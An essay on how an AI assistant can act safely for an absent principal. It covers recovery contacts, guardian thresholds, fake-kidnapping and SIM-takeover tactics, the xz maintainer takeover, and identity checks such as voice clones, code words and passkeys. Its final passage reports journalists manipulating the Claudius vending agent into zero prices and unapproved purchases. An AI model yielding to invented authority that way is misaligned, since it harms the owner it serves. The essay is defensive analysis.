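Google brought the idea back in October 2025, when it began rolling out Recovery Contacts, according to Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack* (2025). A locked-out user sees a number and gives it to a contact, who has 15 minutes to pick it from three options on their own device. Google's *Recovery Contacts* says the contact gets no access to the account. The short deadline makes a stolen number less useful, but it also hurries the contact, who has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

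Google's rules for choosing contacts are stricter than Facebook's were. Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* allows ten contacts per account and lets one person serve at most 25 accounts, a limit like the one Gong and Wang tested. Nobody can add a contact while locked out, so an impostor can't propose a supposed sister during the emergency. A new contact also has to accept the invitation and then wait seven days before helping. Google doesn't allow recovery contacts for accounts in its Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people at high risk of attack. The company may have decided that, for these people, an extra way into the account is worse than a higher risk of lockout.

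Cryptocurrency wallets rely on guardians more heavily, because often no company can reset a lost key. In a "social recovery" wallet, guardians approve the transfer of control to a new key. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues note that Argent's wallet requires a majority of guardians and adds a 48-hour delay. Another review titled *SoK* (2024), on web authentication, describes the Bitkey wallet, whose owner names three contacts and needs two of them to recover access. With the probabilities used above, two out of three gives a 0.7 per cent chance of takeover and a 10.4 per cent chance of lockout. Compared with that, two out of five raises the chance of takeover but greatly lowers the chance of lockout, and three out of five lowers both.

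More guardians help only if the principal has enough suitable people. *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, objects that many users don't have even a couple of people they would trust with their life savings, and that an honest friend may still lose a key or fall for a trick. *ERC-7093* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard that would let owners combine different kinds of guardians under their own rules, which may help people with few close friends. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also found that designs often include little detail about resetting the guardians after a recovery. If a guardian has approved an impostor, the principal needs to replace that guardian before relying on the group again.

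### When the adversary is a relative or partner

The 5 per cent in the worked example fits a stranger with a new email account. Partners, relatives and close friends know far more about a principal and may be the people the principal most needs protection from. Cambridge researchers made this point about Facebook's photo-based login checks in Light Blue Touchpaper's *social authentication harder than it looks* (2012). Someone having an affair wants to hide it from their partner, not from a stranger abroad, and a former partner may want to do damage.

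Schechter and colleagues tested such an adversary in their third experiment. They recruited nine pairs, mostly couples and old friends, and had each person phone the other's trustees to try to get a code. The callers got one from 19 of 42 trustees, or 45 per cent. Of the other 23, only five were unwilling to help, while 14 were unable to provide a code and four were too confused by the request, so some of the failures had little to do with caution. The researchers considered this success rate an upper bound, since the callers were unusually close to their targets and nobody had told the trustees about their role beforehand.

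If each guardian has a 0.45 chance of approving, rather than 0.05, an adversary has about a 41 per cent chance of getting three approvals out of five. If he is one of the five guardians, he needs only two of the other four, and his chance rises to about 61 per cent. These figures assume that the guardians decide independently and that none of them warns the principal, so they may be too high. Even so, a scheme that works well against strangers can offer little protection against a husband.

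No identity check will stop a husband who is on the list and spends the £2,000 on himself, because he is who he says he is and has the authority he claims. The traveller has to rely on the limits she set and on any second approval she required. She can also keep the roles apart by not counting her deputy as a guardian, and by choosing at least some guardians who owe him no loyalty.

For a principal who has left a violent partner, even the contact role is dangerous, because he may want her address more than her money. The assistant can ask a contact whether they have heard from her without revealing where she is, which hospital she named or when she last wrote. She should also be able to name people who may never receive information or authority, whatever their relationship to her. Otherwise, an assistant may trust the partner because he has a marriage certificate.

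She may also have put him on the list under pressure, or before the relationship broke down. She needs a way to remove him without getting his consent or notifying him. A thief who gets into her account could quietly remove her honest guardians the same way. One compromise is to suspend the removed person's powers at once but leave the place empty until a guardian from another circle has spoken to her.

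## Confirming that the principal really cannot be reached

The traveller's list lets her husband order payments once she has not answered for a day. An impostor who can keep her quiet for a day, or time his message to a day when she is out of contact, meets that condition without forging anything. The assistant should therefore test the claim that she is unreachable and ask who might have caused her absence. A case from Utah shows how far attackers will go to keep someone out of reach.

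### The student in the tent

In December 2023 criminals called Kai Zhuang, a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student in Riverdale, Utah, and convinced him that they would harm his parents at home if he didn't send money or if he tried to check on them. The local police chief, Casey Warren, gave the fullest account in KSL's *Chief praises officers who tracked down missing student in cyber kidnapping plot*. Kai asked his parents for extra money and paid it into an account the callers could use. When his parents grew suspicious, the callers made him provide a photograph in which he appeared to be a captive, and demanded a ransom.

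They also told him to leave his host family and go somewhere isolated. He first tried to set up camp on 20 December, but police in Provo arranged for him to go home, according to *Utah Police Find Missing Foreign Exchange Student*. The callers already controlled him by then, police told WSOC-TV, but he did not tell the officers or his host parents. He left again before dawn on Thursday 28 December. That evening his school reported a kidnapping because his parents had received the photograph and a ransom note, Law & Crime reports.

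By the time a detective found him on Sunday, in a tent about 25 miles from Riverdale, his parents had paid $80,000 (Associated Press, *Chinese family pays $80,000 in Utah ‘cyber kidnapping’ case*, 2024). He had no heater and little food, and the police had feared he would freeze to death. One of the first things he wanted was to contact his family to make sure they were safe.

Warren said the callers wanted Kai away from everyone because they expected somebody to involve the police, and "once we contact Kai and know he's safe, the game is up." The ransom demand depended on one false claim, that somebody was holding Kai captive, which anyone who met him could have disproved. Much of the other evidence was real. The photograph showed Kai and came from his own phone, so checking it for edits would probably have found nothing.

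His parents took a useful step when they contacted a liaison at his school, who contacted the host family. The host parents had heard him in the house early that morning and didn't know he had gone. If his parents had asked a few days sooner, when the requests for extra money first worried them, someone could have knocked on his bedroom door. Even that might not have ended the fraud, because the Provo officers met him in person and did not learn about the threats. Whoever finds a missing principal should speak to her alone and ask whether anyone has told her not to talk.

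The FBI told Riverdale police about several similar recent cases involving Chinese exchange students, according to KSL's *Riverdale police say missing foreign exchange student found safe*.

Other criminals do not need the supposed captive's help. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping*, a public notice from December 2025, warns that they take photographs from social media and alter them to look like proof that they are holding someone. The altered picture may lack a scar or tattoo, or get the body's proportions wrong. Some criminals send it as a timed message so the family has little time to study it. The FBI recommends taking a screenshot and always trying to contact the person before considering payment. Contacting the person is a better test than looking for flaws, because editing tools will probably leave fewer of them over time,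 and Kai's photograph may have had none. An AI agent that receives such a picture should save a copy and start looking for its principal, whether or not the image looks real.

### Other ways to arrange a silence

An impostor's simplest method is to wait until the principal is busy or on a flight. According to an FBI notice on business email compromise, fraudulent emails have coincided with the travel dates of the executives they imitated. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* reports that fraudsters may first send a phishing email asking for details such as travel dates. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015) describes callers who pose as lawyers and make contact at the end of the working day or week, when colleagues may have gone home. An assistant that keeps the principal's calendar is an obvious target for questions about when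 she flies. It shouldn't tell a sender whose identity it hasn't verified, and her automatic replies shouldn't give the dates either.

An attacker can also take over the principal's phone number, usually by persuading the phone company to move it to a SIM card he holds. Calls to the principal then reach the attacker, who can ignore them or text back in her name. Bitdefender, a security company, describes such a takeover as a possible first step in a false kidnapping.

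An impostor who doesn't control the principal's phone line may still be able to make her number appear on the screen. The podcast The Perfect Scam (2021) describes the case of Jeremy Vincent, who woke at night to a call from his mother's number and heard a man threaten to harm her. Despite the callers' warnings, Vincent called emergency services, and officers sent to her home in Missouri found her safe.

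Flooding can bury the assistant's question or the principal's answer under hundreds of calls or thousands of junk emails. The attacker can also keep the person who is checking busy. CBS News' *FBI Warns Of Kidnapping Phone Scam That 'Preys On Your Emotions'* lists attempts to keep the target on the phone as a warning sign. FBI tips published in AARP's *virtual kidnapping* suggest trying to reach the supposed victim from another phone, or by text or social media, while the caller is still on the line. An AI agent can do this easily because it can hold one conversation while starting several others.

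Sometimes the impostor is lucky and the principal happens to be unreachable. Harris (2019), in *Kidnapping Scams and How to Spot Them!*, describes an Ohio mother who left her son at a camp in Pennsylvania and the next day got a call from someone who claimed to be holding him. She hung up and called the camp, but its lines were down.

### What an unanswered call is worth

If impostors can make the principal unreachable, an unanswered call to her is weaker evidence for the stand-in's story, even if they succeed only some of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calls to her go unanswered in 90 per cent of genuine emergencies and 10 per cent of ordinary frauds. An unanswered call then favours the story by 9 to 1. If impostors cause or exploit her absence often enough that calls go unanswered in 60 per cent of frauds, an unanswered call favours the story by only 1.5 to 1 (90 divided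 by 60). An assistant that initially thought the story as likely to be true as false should be 90 per cent confident in it in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

Trying more channels may not help much, because a single cause, such as a long flight, can cut the principal off from all of them. Suppose the assistant also tries email and a messaging app, and that 90 per cent of genuine emergencies would keep the principal from answering on any of the three channels. If in an ordinary fraud she misses each channel one time in ten, independently, she misses all three one time in a thousand, so getting no answer is 900 times as likely in a genuine emergency as in a fraud. But if impostors exploit something like a long flight in 60 per cent of frauds, it is only about 1.5 times as likely.

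The assistant should try channels that are unlikely to fail together. Calls, texts and a messaging app tied to the same phone number may all fail if someone takes over that number, but the assistant could still reach the principal through the hotel's front desk or a colleague on the same trip. It should take the hotel's number from the booking, not from the claimant's message.

Time helps against some causes of silence more than others.

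| Cause of the silence | How long it might last | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor waits for a flight or a meeting | Until she lands or comes out | Wait longer than her longest planned absence |
| Someone takes over her phone number | Until she notices and the phone company restores it | Contact her through a channel not tied to the number |
| Someone floods her phone or inbox | As long as the flood continues | Use a channel the attacker is unlikely to know about |
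| Someone frightens her into silence | Days, as with Kai | Have a person find her and speak to her alone |
| Chance, such as a dead battery or a broken line | Usually hours | Try again later and ask someone nearby |

Suppose that after a full day 70 per cent of genuine emergencies and 5 per cent of frauds still produce silence. Silence is then 14 times as likely in a genuine emergency as in a fraud, because most frauds that relied on the principal being on a flight no longer produce it. The assistant has to count the day from its own first attempt to reach the principal. If a claimant writes that nobody has heard from her since Monday, the assistant cannot count that time because it did not observe the silence itself.

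The assistant should also look for signs of tampering, such as a recent change to the principal's phone number, a new rule that forwards her mail, a login from an unfamiliar device or a burst of junk mail. None of these proves fraud; a traveller who has lost her phone, for example, may well have a new number. But tampering could also explain her silence, so the assistant should give less weight to the affected channel and look for one that still works.

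The best witness is someone who can see the principal. *Virtual kidnapping*, from the police chiefs' association IACP, describes a New Jersey family whose local police confirmed that a supposedly kidnapped daughter was safe at school, and the parents didn't pay. In Harris's case, the mother drove to a police station, where officers had to go through the Pennsylvania police to reach someone at the camp. An AI agent can ask hotel staff to knock on the principal's door, or ask a person in the fallback chain to request a police visit. A hospital that refuses to discuss a patient may still pass on a message.

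If someone answers as the principal, the assistant has to make sure it is really her, perhaps with a code word agreed beforehand. A text from her number saying "do whatever my sister asks" is weak evidence if an attacker may control that number.

### The Python index and its missing owners

The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public catalogue from which programmers install Python software, has to decide when a package's owner can no longer be reached. This matters because whoever controls a package can send new code to everyone who updates it. The rules, known as PEP 541, appear in PyPI's *Name Retention*.

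The index's maintainers try to reach the owner at least three times, using the email address in the owner's profile, the one listed with the package, and any they find in its documentation or on its home page. They stop after six weeks. They treat a project as abandoned only if the owner has not responded, has released nothing for twelve months, and has shown no activity on the project's home page, if it has one.

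Someone who wants to continue the project then has to show their failed attempts to contact the owner, improvements to their own copy of the code, and a reason they can't publish it under another name. PyPI's maintainers can still refuse if they have reservations. Under the policy, they will never reassign a name against the wishes of a reachable owner.

PyPI's maintainers try to contact the owner themselves, so they don't rely on a claimant's word that he has tried. They also consider whether the owner is still releasing software, which would show that he is active even if he missed every email. But the prescribed contact routes are all email and may lead to the same inbox. While Python developers were drafting the rules, Coghlan (2017), in *RFC*, proposed also asking on the project's public issue tracker, where users could reply on behalf of an owner who was out of contact. Under the current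 policy, claimants are told to open an issue if they can find a related repository, but the maintainers don't have to ask there. Timkovich (2017), also in *RFC*, wanted the first message to say that another party had asked PyPI to declare the project abandoned, and to give the deadline. An owner is more likely to answer that than a vague "are you still there?"

PyPI's Packaging Workgroup has the final say and may reassign a name even when a claim doesn't meet every requirement. That discretion is useful in unusual cases, but a persuasive impostor would try to exploit it. The procedure is also slow. In *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*, a thread on a Python forum, one claimant describes five weeks of unanswered messages to an owner and a backlog of similar requests. A package can usually wait, because the old version stays available. The traveller may not be able to delay her rent for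 six weeks, so her assistant needs a shorter deadline and, to compensate for the shorter wait, confirmation from someone who can see her that she can't be reached.

### Proving that a key holder is missing

PyPI's staff can weigh the evidence, but some arrangements have nobody to do this. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018) describes three business partners who own a large sum in bitcoin and want every payment to require all three signatures. If one partner dies or loses the secret key she signs with, nobody can ever spend the money. But if the other two can take control whenever she is missing, they could seize it by falsely claiming that she is.

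Zhang, Daian and colleagues, in *Paralysis Proofs* (2019), proposed to settle the question with a public challenge on the blockchain, the shared record of all bitcoin payments. In their design a program in a protected part of a computer chip can also sign for the fund, but only under fixed rules. If two partners accuse the third of being missing, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The program prepares two linked transactions and gives both to the accusers.
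2. The accusers publish the first, which sets aside a tiny sum, such as 0.00001 bitcoin. The accused partner can spend it at once with her own key. The program's signature can spend it only after a delay, such as 144 blocks, or about 24 hours.
3. The second transaction moves the whole fund to the two accusers, but it also has to spend the tiny sum.
4. If the accused partner spends the tiny sum first, the second transaction becomes invalid and she keeps her share of control. If she does nothing, the accusers can publish it after the delay.

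Silence here is stronger evidence that the partner cannot be reached than an unanswered phone call would be. The accusers cannot hide the challenge, because the delay starts only when the first transaction is on the public record. They cannot easily block her reply either, since she can send it through any computer connected to the network. Only her key can produce the reply, so no official has to decide whether to believe it. The researchers argue that a live partner keeps her place no matter how many of the others are dishonest, provided the chip is secure and everyone can reach the blockchain.

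That second condition is the difficult one outside cryptocurrency, because someone can block an email account or a phone line. Even on a blockchain, the partner has to notice the challenge within a day and feel free to answer it. Somebody in Kai's position, who had a phone but feared a threat against his parents, might let the time run out.

The design can also remove partners one after another until a single key controls the fund. An attacker who holds one key could therefore try to keep two other partners from responding instead of stealing their keys. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues list collusion and coercion as ways to get around schemes that require several approvals. In this design, making partners unreachable reduces the number of people an attacker has to coerce.

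Zhang and colleagues also found a mistake that is easy to make after someone goes missing, which is to recalculate the majority from the people who remain. Suppose access requires a majority of four people, which means three approvals, and one of the four disappears. The remaining three must all agree. If the rule changes to a majority of three, two of them can overrule the third, who is alive and has done nothing wrong. In this case the rule should stay at three approvals. The same problem arises when a principal's guardians decide by majority and one of them stops answering.

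In the model, a partner who becomes incapacitated never recovers. But a traveller may wake up two days after an operation, so her assistant should treat her absence as temporary and return control as soon as it confirms she is back.

### When the principal is tired but reachable

Impostors can also take control from someone who answers every important message. Lasse Collin had long maintained xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems use. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes in late 2021. In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that Tan's work was being ignored, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In June, Kumar wrote that "the current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore."

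Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited what he could do. He added that the project was an unpaid hobby. Kumar and another account, Dennis Ens, kept pressing for a new maintainer. By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Tan hid in a new release a back door that could have let an attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. The developer Andres Freund found it the following month.

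The timeline's author thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control, partly because many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online. Collin has not yet given his own full account. He says on his updates page, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), that his article on how it happened is taking much longer than expected.

PyPI's test would have stopped anyone who claimed that Collin had abandoned xz Utils, because he was reachable and still working. But it would not have stopped Tan, because Collin agreed to share control. The people pressuring Collin used his slowness as an argument for replacing him, although a slow maintainer can still be reached. A principal in that position needs help that doesn't require her to give up control. For example, someone can prepare changes for her to approve, and a person she already knows can advise her on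 whether to appoint anyone.

Others seem to have tried the same approach. Ginn and Arasaratnam report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used web software, received similar emails under different names. The senders wanted to become maintainers to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities", though they had done little for the project. The foundation gave none of them access. Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to watch for endorsements from strangers, false urgency and messages that make them feel they are not doing enough.

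The traveller's assistant could face a milder version of this. The sister might write that the traveller is exhausted and wants someone else to handle her money, and the traveller, when asked, might reply only "maybe, can't think about it now". Because the traveller has answered, the condition in her husband's row is not met, and the sister's row still allows no payments. The assistant can ask the traveller again once she has rested, away from the person who wants the role. Meanwhile, it can keep making the payments she has already approved.

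## Checking who the claimant is

Suppose the traveller has not answered for a day, and the assistant has good reason to think she is out of reach. Her husband is now allowed to order payments. The assistant receives a message in his name requesting that it send £600 to her landlord. The list defines what he is allowed to do, but the assistant still doesn't know whether he wrote the message.

An identity check shows only that the claimant has something, such as a fact, a voice, a phone or a key. The assistant has to infer that the claimant is the husband from the assumption that only he would have it. The harder that thing is for an impostor to get, the safer the inference.

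Senders choose the name shown beside their emails and chat messages, so an AI agent that recognises people by display name will accept anyone who types the right one. Caller numbers are little better, because impostors can fake those too. An email from the husband's usual address is stronger evidence if the mail service has confirmed that the address wasn't forged, but it shows only that the sender can use his mailbox. The assistant can still use a name or number to decide whose record to open.

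### What the claimant knows

An impostor can guess, look up or buy the answers to personal questions. In 2009 the four most popular webmail providers all used such questions to reset passwords, according to *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009).

The first large measurement came from Google. *Secrets, lies, and account recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) used hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million recovery claims from 2013, and found security questions far less secure than passwords. *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), Google's summary of the study, reports that a single guess ("pizza") matched the favourite food of 19.7 per cent of English-speaking users. Ten guesses found the city of birth of 39 per cent of Korean-speaking users.

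The owners did badly too, as 40 per cent of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers when they needed them. Tastes also change, and owners gave the right favourite food 74 per cent of the time after a month but only 47 per cent after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. Answers that are harder to guess tend to be harder to remember, and only 9 per cent of users could give the frequent flyer number they had registered. Some users invented answers to be safer, but many of them invented the same ones. Google said it used the questions only as a last resort and never as the sole proof of ownership.

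Google's figures are from 2015, but people still improvise such questions, for example by asking a caller to name the family dog. The figures are also for an attacker who guesses popular answers, whereas a brother-in-law would already know the dog's name.

Asking more questions helps less than it seems to. Bursztein and Caron calculated that if Google asked for both the city of birth and the father's middle name, an attacker with ten guesses would get both right 1 per cent of the time, while owners would recall both only 59 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent comes from multiplying the two guessing rates (6.9 per cent and 14.6 per cent), so it applies only if getting one answer right doesn't make getting the other right more likely. That isn't true of an attacker with a leaked file of answers. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) describes a leak from a dating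 website that exposed 3.9 million answers in plain text, and the victims couldn't change their mothers' maiden names afterwards the way they could change their passwords.

A claimant may know the husband's birth date, address and manager's name. Clorox's fallback check also used the manager's name. Suppose, for illustration, that the real husband always knows all three facts and that an impostor has a 5 per cent chance of knowing each. If those chances were independent, three right answers would multiply the odds that the claimant is the husband by 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But the facts may share a source, like the faces in Arup's video meeting. If one impostor in ten has bought a leaked personnel file that contains all three, at least 10 per cent of impostors pass, and the right answers multiply the odds by only about 10. The assistant should count all the facts that could have come from one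 file, mailbox or relative as a single check. A second check is worth much more if the impostor has to break in somewhere else to pass it.

### Voices

An impostor needs a recording of the husband and a cloning service to sound like him. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The median listener said yes to all pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83 per cent of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11 per cent of pairs from two people with similar voices.

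Recognising the husband's voice therefore multiplies the odds that it is him by about 9 (100 divided by 11) if the only alternative is an impostor whose natural voice sounds similar. If the alternative is an impostor using a clone of the husband's voice, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2 (100 divided by 83).

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger test, collected nearly 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone as the same speaker in 59 per cent of responses. That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because they recognised the speaker in a different real recording only 69 per cent of the time, which is again about 1.2 times as often.

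Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to partners and friends. The traveller might well recognise a clone of her husband's voice as fake, but the assistant can't reach her.

A listener can also judge whether a voice sounds machine-made, regardless of whose it is. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 people in an online game with voices from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2 per cent of fakes but accepted only 64.1 per cent of real recordings. In a similar 2021 study, both figures were about 73 per cent. People have become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at catching fake ones. A helper who hung up on every voice that seemed artificial would turn away more than a third of genuine callers.

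The setting may matter too. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used scripts from scam calls, and their 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The study used only 16 clips and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those particular voices more than people's ability in general. Still, the listeners gave many of their wrong answers with moderate or high confidence.

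Training seems to help only a little. Müller and Choong's players were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds reached 71 per cent. They learned the right answer after every clip, which does not happen on a real phone call. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

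Müller and Choong's own detector did much better, at 94.5 per cent, though it fell to 83.7 per cent on voices from systems built like language models. Detectors often do worse on voices from systems that are new to them. Even when a detector correctly classifies a voice as human, it doesn't establish whose voice it is. Software that compares voices does check whose voice it is, but a clone may pass because it is made to match the speaker's. Tang and Groh expect that an ordinary bank system would probably accept clones as the customer.

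### Faces on video

For a video call, an impostor needs one public photograph of the husband and a consumer graphics card. People are already close to chance at spotting the newest generated video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, who correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real clips and 52.6 per cent of the fakes. They caught 25.2 per cent of one generator's fakes, about the rate at which they called real clips fake, so they probably could not tell that generator's clips from real ones.

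*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a better result, with 282 of 390 deepfakes caught. But its participants were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they misjudged the deepfakes more often. Someone who is good at spotting fake faces may also not be good at spotting fake voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people beat chance at both, but concluded that the two tasks don't rely on one general skill.

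Software that detects fake video can go out of date quickly. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of altered faces. They scored each by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector fell from 94.3 per cent on an older test to 49.8 per cent on the new clips, and the best scored 69.7 per cent. After the researchers retrained the best type of detector on videos from one recent generator, it scored at least 93 per cent against three of the four commercial generators, but only about 70 per cent against the fourth.

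None of those clips had to respond to anyone. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested live face swaps by asking people to turn their heads, smile or cover part of their faces in random order while software looked for flaws. The system accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent). These rates are rough because the test involved only six participants and two face-swap tools. Covering the face with a hand made one tool harder to detect than sitting still did, perhaps because the researchers had switched on a feature that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face.

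Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that a live person with an unaltered face is on the call. The assistant still has to compare that face with a photograph it already had of the husband. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should no longer accept a familiar voice or face without further checks, and the measurements support this.

### Calling back

To call back, the assistant ends the conversation, calls the number the traveller recorded before she left, and asks whoever answers whether he has just requested £600 for the landlord. It should state the amount and the payee, because the husband may have asked for something else or for nothing. To pass this check, an impostor needs control of the husband's phone or number, which is harder to get than a recording of his voice.

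Like any out-of-band check, this one fails if the claimant supplied the number. The assistant should use only a number recorded before the request, never one from the message's signature or a website linked in the message. If the claimant says the husband has a new number, the assistant should still call the old one, because no row lets a deputy change the record.

Google's data give a rough idea of how often genuine people would fail a callback. Owners succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with a code sent to their phones and nearly 75 per cent of the time with one sent by email, both better than with personal questions. A husband in a family emergency could do worse. An impostor can pass by stealing the phone, taking over the number, or answering it while the husband is in the shower.

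### Code words

The FBI advises families to agree on a code word, though it gives no figures on how well this works. Giving the word proves only that the speaker knows it. If a couple picked it at random and told nobody else, someone who gives it to the wife is probably her husband. An impostor with three guesses at a word drawn at random from a list of 2,000 has a 0.15 per cent chance of getting it right. The couple loses that protection if they choose their dog's name, which is much easier to guess.

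People forget code words. In Google's data, only 55 per cent of users could give their first phone number, and an arbitrary word that nobody has used for a year may be even harder to remember. The couple should practise the code word shortly before she leaves.

Reuse is a less obvious problem. Once the husband has said the word, everyone on the line knows it. An impostor could phone him, pretend to be the assistant, ask for the word and use it a few minutes later. With a numbered list of single-use words, a stolen word works only once. The words can also come in pairs, where the assistant gives the first and the husband replies with the second. A caller who doesn't know the first word then can't get the second from him.

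Someone who threatens the husband can make him reveal the list, so the couple can agree on an extra word that means he is acting under pressure. If he uses it, the assistant should sound as if it has accepted him, but hold the payment and alert another person on the list.

### Passkeys and signed messages

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, called keys, that a phone or computer creates. The device keeps the private key and gives the public key to the service. When the husband signs in, the service sends a random challenge. He unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses the private key to produce a reply that the service checks with the public key. An impostor can't sign in with anything leaked from the service, and the husband has no secret to read out over the phone. The reply is valid only for the genuine web address, so a look-alike site can't reuse it.

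With a signed message, the device signs the request itself. If the signed text includes the payee, the amount, the date and a serial number, nobody can change £600 to £6,000 without making the signature invalid. The assistant can also prevent a request from being reused by refusing serial numbers it has seen before.

Both methods prove only that somebody could use the enrolled key. That person may be a thief who knows the PIN, a relative whose fingerprint also unlocks the phone, or the husband being coerced. Many passkeys also sync between devices through an Apple or Google account. An impostor who gets through that account's recovery process, for example by deceiving a help desk, may be able to obtain them.

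If the sister never created a key, not having one is no evidence against her. Creating one during the emergency won't help, because it would show only that later messages come from the same claimant. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, have to allow for applicants who can't complete the usual checks. In slides about the revised guidelines, NIST recommends that services accept references from people who know the applicant, and allows services to combine such exceptions with limited or temporary access.

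### When an AI agent does the checking

An AI agent that cannot make phone calls can send a one-time code to the recorded number or email address and ask the claimant to repeat it in the conversation where the request arrived. A correct answer shows either that the claimant can read messages sent there or that he has tricked the husband into passing the code on. The message should therefore state the code's purpose, for example "This code approves £600 to your wife's landlord. Do not share it."

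Many agents see only text, so an impostor needs to imitate the husband's writing rather than his voice. A language model can probably help with that if the impostor has a few of the husband's emails. An agent reading a transcript of a phone call can't hear the caller, and a line in the transcript such as "caller's voice verified" is just another claim unless it comes from a system the agent already trusts.

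The agent may also start each conversation without remembering the last. If it saves only the display name of someone who passed a check, anyone who later uses that name can be treated as verified. It needs to save the account identifier, which the messaging platform assigns and users can't edit. It also needs to count failed attempts across conversations, because an impostor can easily open a hundred chats and try three code words in each.

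Before the principal leaves, the agent should have at least this record for every substitute:

- The substitute's name, and which row of the list applies to them.
- Two ways to reach them that don't depend on the same phone or account, with the date the principal entered each.
- Their permanent account identifier on any platform where they may write to the agent.
- A set of unused code words, preferably in a separate program that tells the agent only whether a word is right. A claimant can't talk the agent into revealing words it has never seen.
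- Their public key, if they have one.
- The date on which each of these last worked in a test.

Birth dates and pets' names don't belong in the record. They prove little, and a leak of the record would help an impostor elsewhere.

### Matching the check to the action

How much proof the assistant needs depends on what an impostor could do if the assistant said yes. The amounts in the table are examples and assume the husband's limit of £2,000.

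| Check | What it proves | How it fails | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name or caller number | Somebody entered that name or number | Anyone can copy it | Finding the right record |
| Personal facts | The claimant knows them | Guessing, a leak, a relative; genuine people forget | Nothing on its own |
| Familiar voice or face on a call the claimant started | The claimant resembles the substitute | Clones and face swaps; listeners also reject real people | Nothing on its own |
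| Live video with random gestures and an earlier photograph | A live person resembles the photograph | Newer face-swap tools; some genuine people fail | Small actions that are easy to undo, such as moving an appointment |
| Callback, or a code sent to a recorded contact | The claimant controls that contact | Stolen phone, number takeover, lost phone | Up to £200 to someone the principal has paid before |
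| One-time code word | The claimant has learned the word | Forgetting, trickery, threats | Up to £200 to someone the principal has paid before |
| Callback and code word together | The claimant has both | A stolen phone that also holds the words; threats | Up to £2,000 to people the principal has paid before |
| Passkey or signed request | The claimant can use the enrolled key | No enrolment, a known PIN, a weak recovery process, threats | Up to £2,000 to people the principal has paid before |
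| Signed request and a callback to a different device | The claimant has the key and the other device | Threats, or a thief who has taken both | Large or irreversible actions, if the claimant's row allows them |

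## Checking that the claimant holds the authority claimed

Even if the sister passes every identity check, her row in the traveller's list allows no payments. An agent can settle most questions about authority by checking the list, but authority can change after the principal leaves. A court can appoint someone to manage the principal's money, a company's board can replace a director, and an executor takes over if the principal dies. People with such authority usually prove it with a document, but impostors can send forged ones. In late 2025 a newspaper reporter used forged company papers to oust the AI agent in charge of a vending machine.

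### The forged board of a vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the newspaper's newsroom. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. An agent called Claudius started with $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat app. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, and many tried to talk Claudius into giving things away.

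The first version of Claudius cut every price to zero without seeing any paperwork. Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, had accused it of breaking a company rule he had invented about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Barry's job was real, but nothing in the Journal's account suggests that it gave him authority over the machine's prices. Around the same time, Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

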